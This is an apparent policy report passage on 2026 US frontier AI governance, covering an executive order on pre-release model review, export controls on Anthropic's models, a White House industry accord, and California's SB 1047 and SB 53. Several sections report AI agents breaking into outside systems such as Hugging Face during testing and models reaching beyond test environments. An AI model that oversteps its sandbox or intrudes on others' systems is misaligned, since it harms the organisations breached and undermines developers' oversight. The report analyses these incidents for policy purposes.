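Under the May draft, developers could have given national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 other Trump allies went further, signing an open letter that urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found 79% in favour of government testing before release and 87% in favour of a power to block models that threaten national security. Respondents did not have to weigh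 that power against slower products or a smaller lead over China, so the poll is stronger evidence that voters will accept such measures than that they will vote for them.

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours before the start, when some were already on their way. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned the president that morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken with him. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, and that America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

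Sacks's main objections, according to a Politico report cited by Kahn, were that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Days earlier, he had attended briefings on the order and reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order, while the heads of two of their rivals lobbied against it. Commercial interest does not easily explain their opposition. xAI had already agreed to give CAISI early access, so Musk can hardly have objected to testing itself. Semafor reported that the opponents succeeded because they had allies on the staffs of the vice president and the National Economic Council, whose own director had proposed licensing. This was an extreme case of Olson's point about small groups, since three well-connected men needed little organisation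 to undo weeks of negotiation between departments.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the White House had abandoned nearly the mildest measure available. The draft order dealt mainly with the government's own defences and included an explicit statement that it did not authorise licensing. If even this was too much, they wrote, then voluntary cooperation was the most the administration would support, not a starting point for stronger policy. They also criticised the lack of a settled process for resolving disagreements, which left policy dependent on whom the president had spoken to last. They expected that, without an order, officials would obtain access to models case by case and through back channels, and then overreact when a serious attack came.

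They conceded that, under the order, a company that waited 90 days would ship later than one that did not take part, and that officials who helped choose the early users could favour some firms over others. They also doubted whether CAISI had the resources for the work, and cited Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who had pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model were reviewed, testers would have about six under review at any time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. Chilson's point is a good argument for a short window, or for a threshold high enough to leave most models out, but it is not an argument against review itself.

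### What the signed order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, without a ceremony. The period of government access had shrunk from 90 days to 30, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the most significant change from earlier drafts. Sacks now approved, and in a post that Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes, he called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could do the review alongside their other release preparations. He added that lawyers had assured him the 30 days were calendar days, not business days.

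The cut from 90 days to 30 addressed his complaint about delay but not his other fear, because a later president could make a 30-day scheme compulsory just as easily. Either he cared more about speed than about keeping the scheme voluntary, or he accepted the best terms he could get.

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process with four steps:

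1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model does qualify, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
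4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports generally described the process as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before the public gets it. Sacks's claim that the process causes no delay is therefore true only for a company that would have released its model in stages anyway.

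Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The draft that Trump had refused to sign contained the same sentence. It gives developers less protection than it appears to. Just Security pointed out that even without this sentence, the president would have needed authority from Congress to create a licensing system. The sentence also applies only to section 3 and does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law.

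The order covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its own developers, would fall outside it unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes this focus as part of a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. It also notes that the order came with no new money, even though it tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. On this report's scale of commitment, the order amounts to a voluntary security agreement with companies.

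Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. The same day, OpenAI also called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, and for independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* observed that such rules would favour large, well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Those effects may well be among OpenAI's motives, but its motives have little bearing on whether testing would reduce the risk.

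Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order was on the whole a step in the right direction, but he worried about how much discretion it gives the NSA director. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" this discretion against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

### Export controls on Anthropic, pressure on OpenAI

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models without using the order. On 12 June it sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular firm needs an export licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could make its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the public version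 of Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night (Fortune, 2026), presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

The government did not publish the letter, but the main facts are in little doubt. The Congressional Research Service refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and law firms advised their clients on the consequences. The Commerce Department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, so it lasted 18 days.

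Less is known about the pressure on OpenAI. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed leaks that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, and that it was doing so under pressure from the Trump administration. Stratfor does not identify the department responsible or mention a formal order. OpenAI may not have needed one, since Anthropic's models were still under restriction that day and OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

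A common criticism of voluntary schemes is that they leave officials free to do as they like, and officials had wide discretion in June. Within a month they had restricted one company by a confidential letter and another, it seems, by persuasion, and neither the public nor other developers knew what would make a model subject to such restrictions. The legal basis of the letter was also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export rules a strained fit, partly because Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the control category that would have covered model weights in May 2025. Such a letter is hard to challenge in court because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action.

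But officials did not get this power from the voluntary scheme, and they might keep it under a mandatory one. The Commerce Department used export-control law, which was available before the order and would still be available if Congress made testing compulsory. To limit officials' discretion, a law would have to say when they may restrict a model and prevent them from using other powers to avoid those conditions. Anthropic asked for something close to the first requirement. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

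The restriction ended in less than three weeks. It had cut off American customers as well as foreign ones, which a government eager to lead in AI would not want to do for long. The evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic in particular is mixed. In May, Kahn noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British government, yet the White House had not applied the same scrutiny to its release. By late June OpenAI faced restrictions too, which makes it less likely that officials were targeting Anthropic. Nobody outside the government can be sure without seeing the reasons for each decision.

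The June events partly confirm Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvised control, although they had expected it to result from the lack of an order, and one was already in place. In their defense, the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, because agencies had until 1 August to write it.

The White House treated rivalry with China first as a reason to leave AI companies alone and then, a month later, as a reason to restrict them. In May Trump refused to sign an order under which companies could choose to give the government 90 days of access. In June his administration took two finished American products off the market, apparently because officials saw this as a way to keep a dangerous capability from adversaries. Stratfor warned that restrictions like these could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their own models abroad, which is what Sacks had feared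 from a much milder measure.

Commerce had thus reached the highest step on the scale, enforcement at a cost, without a general duty that applied to all developers. Under a binding duty, every developer would have known in advance what the government expected. The letter to Anthropic bound only that company, for 18 days, and gave the others little idea of what was expected of them.

### A framework kept secret

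The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The next day it presented the text to selected companies, but it did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies had commented on an earlier draft, but they could not copy or photograph the final version at the August meeting, and some participants have since been working largely from memory.

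Public information about the contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that the framework applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final models.

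The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because open models have the strongest case for review before release. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June. Supporters of open models could answer that Chinese developers release strong open models outside the reach of any American scheme, so reviewing only American ones would burden American developers and protect little. This race argument is stronger here than in most cases, but it depends on American open models being no more capable than Chinese ones.

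In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release. The gap exists because the order has the government look at models that are about to go to outside users, which is of little use when a model does damage while its developer is still testing it. A White House official replied that the government was still working with industry to carry out the framework. Companies were still unsure which models it covered, and one person summed up the definition as "you know what I mean".

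There are reasons for some secrecy. A published cyber benchmark could show attackers which skills the government fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but they don't explain why the procedure, the confidentiality rules or the criteria for trusted partners should be secret. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

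Critics with very different politics reached similar conclusions. From the libertarian side, Londoño (2026) objected to keeping the testing rules secret. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary "in name only". Sacks had predicted much the same in May, though he wanted less government involvement, while the Center objected to involvement without public rules. Both may be right about the effect, since a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models may not feel free to decline a review. But the clearest evidence of compulsion so far is the June restrictions, which came before the framework. When Conner (2026) listed the remaining unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October, the White House had still not published the framework's text, and outsiders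 could not tell how many models had gone through it.

It was still unclear whether a developer in the scheme could share its model with foreign governments. Britain's institute, the most experienced tester outside the United States, depends on early access to American models, so a rule against sharing would weaken it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed two changes that would leave the scheme voluntary. It objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. It suggested that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, since they already do classified work and don't depend on AI companies for money, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes look practical, and neither would reveal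 the benchmark. They would make decisions under the order easier to trust, but they would not have affected the letter to Anthropic, and the Commerce Department could send another under the same export rules.

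## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Executive Order 14409 dealt with finished models that an adversary might use or steal. In the three months after Trump signed it, several developers disclosed that models they were still testing had broken into other organisations' computers, with no adversary involved. If serious incidents can persuade a government that opposes regulation to accept it, these had a good chance of doing so. The administration responded on 29 September with a one-page voluntary agreement, signed by Trump and the leaders of six companies.

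### What the companies disclosed

Someone broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were probably responsible. The break-in alarmed lawmakers and led to new calls for regulation, as Giella reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

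On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. The Anadolu Agency reported that these cases went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest about three months after it happened. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta reported in early August that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI's models also got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In late September the Associated Press reported a further disclosure by OpenAI that its agents had probed US government websites.

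These events only partly fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event. They were sudden and happened to real organisations, but a break-in at a software platform gives television crews much less to film than an oil spill does. The public also depended on the companies for most of the facts. But the organised pressure for new policy that Birkland thought important did come in September, from the industry itself.

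### The companies ask for rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Around the same time, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that models were improving faster than the measures meant to keep them safe.

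The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and promised to do the same. Musk posted that "Dario is right". A company can let in evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but Amodei most needed a government for the second step, because no company can coordinate an industry's pace alone.

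Trump was not interested. Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) reported that, speaking in Ireland on 13 September, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen". By then the warnings were coming from the heads of America's leading AI companies. Trump summed up the stakes as "Whoever wins AI wins." By the next day, according to Axios, he had also written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) called the episode a new test of whether the federal government was willing and able to act.

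Other Republicans gave reasons for holding back. David Sacks said that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought the frontier was moving too fast, they could slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Some investors close to Trump suspected that the dominant companies wanted rules that would protect their position. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and warned Congress against rushing into rules it did not yet understand, but he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet as soon as possible. At least one Trump ally, Michigan's Republican Senate candidate Mike Rogers, went further and said Amodei's essay had convinced him that development had to slow down so that government could catch up.

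On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Johnson got a meeting much like the one he wanted. AI safety was only part of its purpose. A Quinnipiac University poll, cited in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, had found 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump said the executives had agreed to do more for local schools or reduce energy costs, and predicted that data centres would become "very popular".

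### What the accord contains

Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had published safety frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, so the accord does not include two developers that had already accepted some responsibility for frontier risks.

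The main part is a list of four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full. Each company agreed to do the following:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
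2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

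The first layer goes further than Executive Order 14409 because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyber capability, and it begins during training. It also addresses models that act against their developers' wishes. The administration had spent more than a year shifting its focus from safety to security, yet it endorsed a promise about loss of control, in wording that closely follows the summer's disclosures.

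The accord's other layers resemble American law on company accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made listed companies assess their financial controls and have independent directors oversee their auditors. Large companies must also have an outside auditor check the controls. The arrangement works tolerably well because auditors apply published accounting standards and a regulator inspects their work. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The AI accord has no comparable standards, inspections or criminal penalties.

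### What it leaves open

Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could approve every control without assessing whether the controls are good enough. Suppose a developer's policy is to have one engineer read the log of its agents' activity once a week. If the engineer does so, the control is operating as intended, even though an attack as short as the three-day one on Hugging Face could begin and end between readings.

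Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing. The accord also sets no threshold for what counts as a frontier model and no test of an auditor's independence, so a company can hire a firm that hopes to be hired again. The auditors report to the board, and no clause gives the government or the public a right to see their findings. Companies also don't have to tell anyone outside when a model causes an incident. Hugging Face could announce its own break-in, but a victim that failed to notice one would depend on the developer to disclose it voluntarily.

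The accord's largest omission is that it specifies no result that would oblige a company to stop. Five of the six signatories had promised in Seoul to hold back any model whose risk stayed above their own threshold. The accord requires them to fix the problems they identify, which might include stopping, but it does not require them to stop while a problem remains unfixed.

The agreement sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might still get into legal trouble. A company would be legally safer if it promised little and said little about how well it was keeping its promises.

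The signatories agreed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required it. The clause doesn't commit Trump to support a bill, but members of Congress who want to make outside audits compulsory can now quote a document he signed. Democrats won both houses in November, so such a bill may well reach him.

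### A new name and a task force

The "super intelligence" order that Trump signed the same day applies to official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not require agencies to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Trump objected that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had urged the change at the United Nations a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

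Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at every kind of thinking. The order uses the term more broadly, for everything that an existing statute defines as artificial intelligence, including programs that suggest films. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises the statute's definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations for objectives set by people.

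This could matter for safety law because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Such a ban is harder to explain to voters if the government uses the word for a chatbot that helps people renew their passports. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition for Congress to enact and to say whether it should change or replace the existing definition of AI. A narrow definition could give future safety laws a clear target, but if the proposal only renames the existing one, lawmakers will need another word for the systems that worry them most.

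At the signing, Trump said that he would name someone to oversee the accord and that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how auditors and boards behave under a regulator's scrutiny. He now coordinates the intelligence agencies, so his appointment suggests that the White House still sees AI risk largely as a security matter.

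Clayton's role in November fits that reading. After outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, he said officials had investigated and found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by another state. Vance told Fox News that the administration did not see a crisis coming but had to be prepared for everything.

### The December deadlines

The accord contains no dates. Task force members met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

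| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates improve the accord considerably, because outsiders can now tell if a company is late, but their order is odd. The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards those auditors will apply are due. The first board review is due on the same day as the standards, so a committee that meets on time may have very little to review. The wording on the board meeting is also the weakest, because the companies only aim to hold one and would not break the commitment if they tried and failed.

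A company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly auditor and holding a short meeting. It would show more commitment by naming its auditor, letting the auditor see models during training and publishing at least a summary of the findings. A board committee's decision to delay a model because of an auditor's report would be stronger evidence still, though outsiders might never hear of it.

### The case for self-policing

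Sacks treated the accord as a success, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. He has a point, because developers know their own systems better than any official does, and techniques for controlling agents are changing so quickly that a detailed rule could be out of date before it took effect.

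The administration could also cite OpenAI as an example of a company policing itself. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the signing, though no law required it to, and Altman said that "pacing our progress" sometimes meant not training a model. But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI acted only after the damage it had been warned about.

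Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing and said that incidents like the summer's would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes both men and notes that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. Pascal's argument rests on developers' incentives, because a developer that cuts its testing short releases its product sooner, while much of the cost of a break-in falls on the organisation whose systems the model enters. Developers still gain as much from speed under the accord as they did before.

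Sacks's advice that worried companies should slow themselves down is harder to answer. If Amodei and Altman think the danger is great enough, the simple race game described earlier suggests that they should hold back even without a law. Their best reply is that one company slowing down makes the world hardly any safer if its rivals carry on, so each needs a way to check that the others are slowing down too. The accord doesn't provide one, since each company's auditor reports to that company's board. The companies could agree on a pace at their regular meetings, but a pact among competitors to delay products might breach antitrust law, and the accord gives them no exemption.

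Johnson's warning about rules that Congress does not understand is a reasonable objection to a statute that prescribes how to contain an agent. It applies less to a duty to report break-ins, which requires far less technical knowledge and would give Congress the information it needs for later rules.

### How far the incidents moved the White House

The accord is a voluntary agreement with companies, which puts it at the same level of commitment as Executive Order 14409 and the promises Biden obtained in July 2023. The task force could become a public institution with some influence, but so far it is a group of senior officials with other jobs. On the day he signed, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology and said the race with China had no second place. He had agreed with China the week before to set up a channel for AI incidents, and he made it clear that he did not want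 to cooperate much further.

The incidents therefore seem to have changed what the government committed to more than how strongly it committed. Even this change is hard to attribute to them alone, because the election, the opposition to data centres and the companies' own warnings all came at the same time. The clause about models that hack in unintended ways almost certainly comes from the incidents, but Trump might have wanted an agreement before the election anyway.

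In June the government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models, apparently because it feared what adversaries might do with them. It did not publicly order any developer to withdraw a model over the summer's break-ins, even though those had actually happened. This may be because officials had learned how much a shutdown hurts American customers, or because OpenAI had already paused some of its work. But one would also expect this difference from a government that takes AI security more seriously than AI safety, and that will compel a developer to act when it fears a foreign adversary but not when the developer has lost control of its own model.

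## US state safety laws and the attempts to override them

While the White House relied on voluntary agreements, some states passed binding laws for frontier AI developers. California passed the first, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and New York followed. Since 2025, Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws, first through legislation and, when that failed, by executive order and in court.

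### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure in Biden's order, if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of these models that cost more than $10 million to retrain. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyber attack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them.

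Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan that included tests for critical harm, and be able to shut the model down. It could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

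The shutdown duty, which critics called a "kill switch", worried people who publish open models, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Some of the worry remained, because the developer still had to take reasonable care that some modified copies did not cause critical harm.

SB 1047 would have imposed narrower liability than Michigan Public (2024) suggested when it reported that the bill would have made companies liable for harms caused by their models. Only the attorney general and whistleblowers could have sued under it, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a good defence. Reasonable care is the default standard in common law, as thezvi points out in *Guide to SB 1047*. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have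 reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages.

### Who fought over it

The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. Fortune (2024) reported on 28 August that the Assembly had voted 41 to 9, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day.

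OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that regulation should come from the federal government. Wiener replied that leaving would not exempt companies, since the bill covered any company doing business in the state. Meta feared liability for what other people did with its open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said that academics and small developers would suffer if large companies stopped publishing models for them to build on.

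The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Elon Musk also supported the bill, though he called the decision tough. Anthropic had asked for changes, and in August Wiener made many of them, replacing a stricter standard with reasonable care and dropping criminal penalties. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Wiener called the result "a reasonable, light-touch bill" (Fortune, 2024). The industry was divided, and its largest companies lost badly in the legislature, but Newsom could still veto the bill.

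### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he accepted more of Wiener's case than most opponents had, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate and to the evidence behind the bill.

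He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He may be right about some risks, such as a small model trained on biological data. But a law that misses some dangerous models can still be useful. The obvious fix, covering more models, would burden the small companies that critics of the bill wanted to protect.

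Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Regulating by use makes sense for software that screens job applicants, but it works less well for catastrophic misuse, because someone can seek help with a weapon through the same chat window that other people use for everyday questions.

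His better argument was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, and he noted that the US AI Safety Institute was already working on guidance. Little independent evidence existed in 2024, which was a fair reason to doubt the ban on releasing risky models, but not the duty to test models and keep the results.

Finally, he wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 partly provided one, since a state agency would have revised the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the agency could have adjusted the $100 million threshold only for inflation.

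Newsom's veto message opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He did not say that he feared losing them, but his next decision suggests that this fear would explain the veto at least as well as his objections do.

### What survived in SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, would help develop new rules. Wiener drew on the group's report for a new bill, SB 53. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. The law adopts key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

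| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company sets its own thresholds and must follow its own plan |
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No rule |
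| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No rule |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | No rule |
| Protection for whistleblowers | All employees, including contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
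| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for a repeat, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 are different kinds of law, although Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as "a stricter version" of SB 53. Under SB 1047 the state could have argued that a model was too dangerous to release, whereas under SB 53 it can mostly argue that a company broke its own rules or misled the public about them. The final law does not even include an amendment, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, that would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

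The duty to follow a published plan fills one gap in the Seoul commitments, which companies could break without legal consequences. A company may rewrite its plan, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. An order about finished models would not cover those risks. The penalties are small for the companies that can be fined, which earn more than $500 million a year, because the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

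The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a useful test of the narrower reporting duty. SB 1047 treated it as an incident if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's agents would probably have met that description. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so under SB 1047 it would have had until 23 July to tell the attorney general.

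Under SB 53, a reportable incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Since nobody appears to have died or been hurt at Hugging Face, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on that exception, and the deadline would have been 4 August. A later analysis for the California Assembly shows that amendments deliberately limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

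SB 53 addressed few of Newsom's objections to SB 1047. It keeps the same computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from most duties, so it is no better at covering a small but dangerous model. Its requirements don't depend on how people use a model. It is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The law does address his complaint about evidence, by requiring companies to disclose more of it. But the changes mainly lowered the cost to companies, which suggests that cost mattered more to him than his veto message implied.

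*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) called the veto a setback. An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) shows that two of these groups later sponsored the weaker bill. They had reason to settle for it, since a second veto would have left them with nothing.

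### New York, and the return of audits

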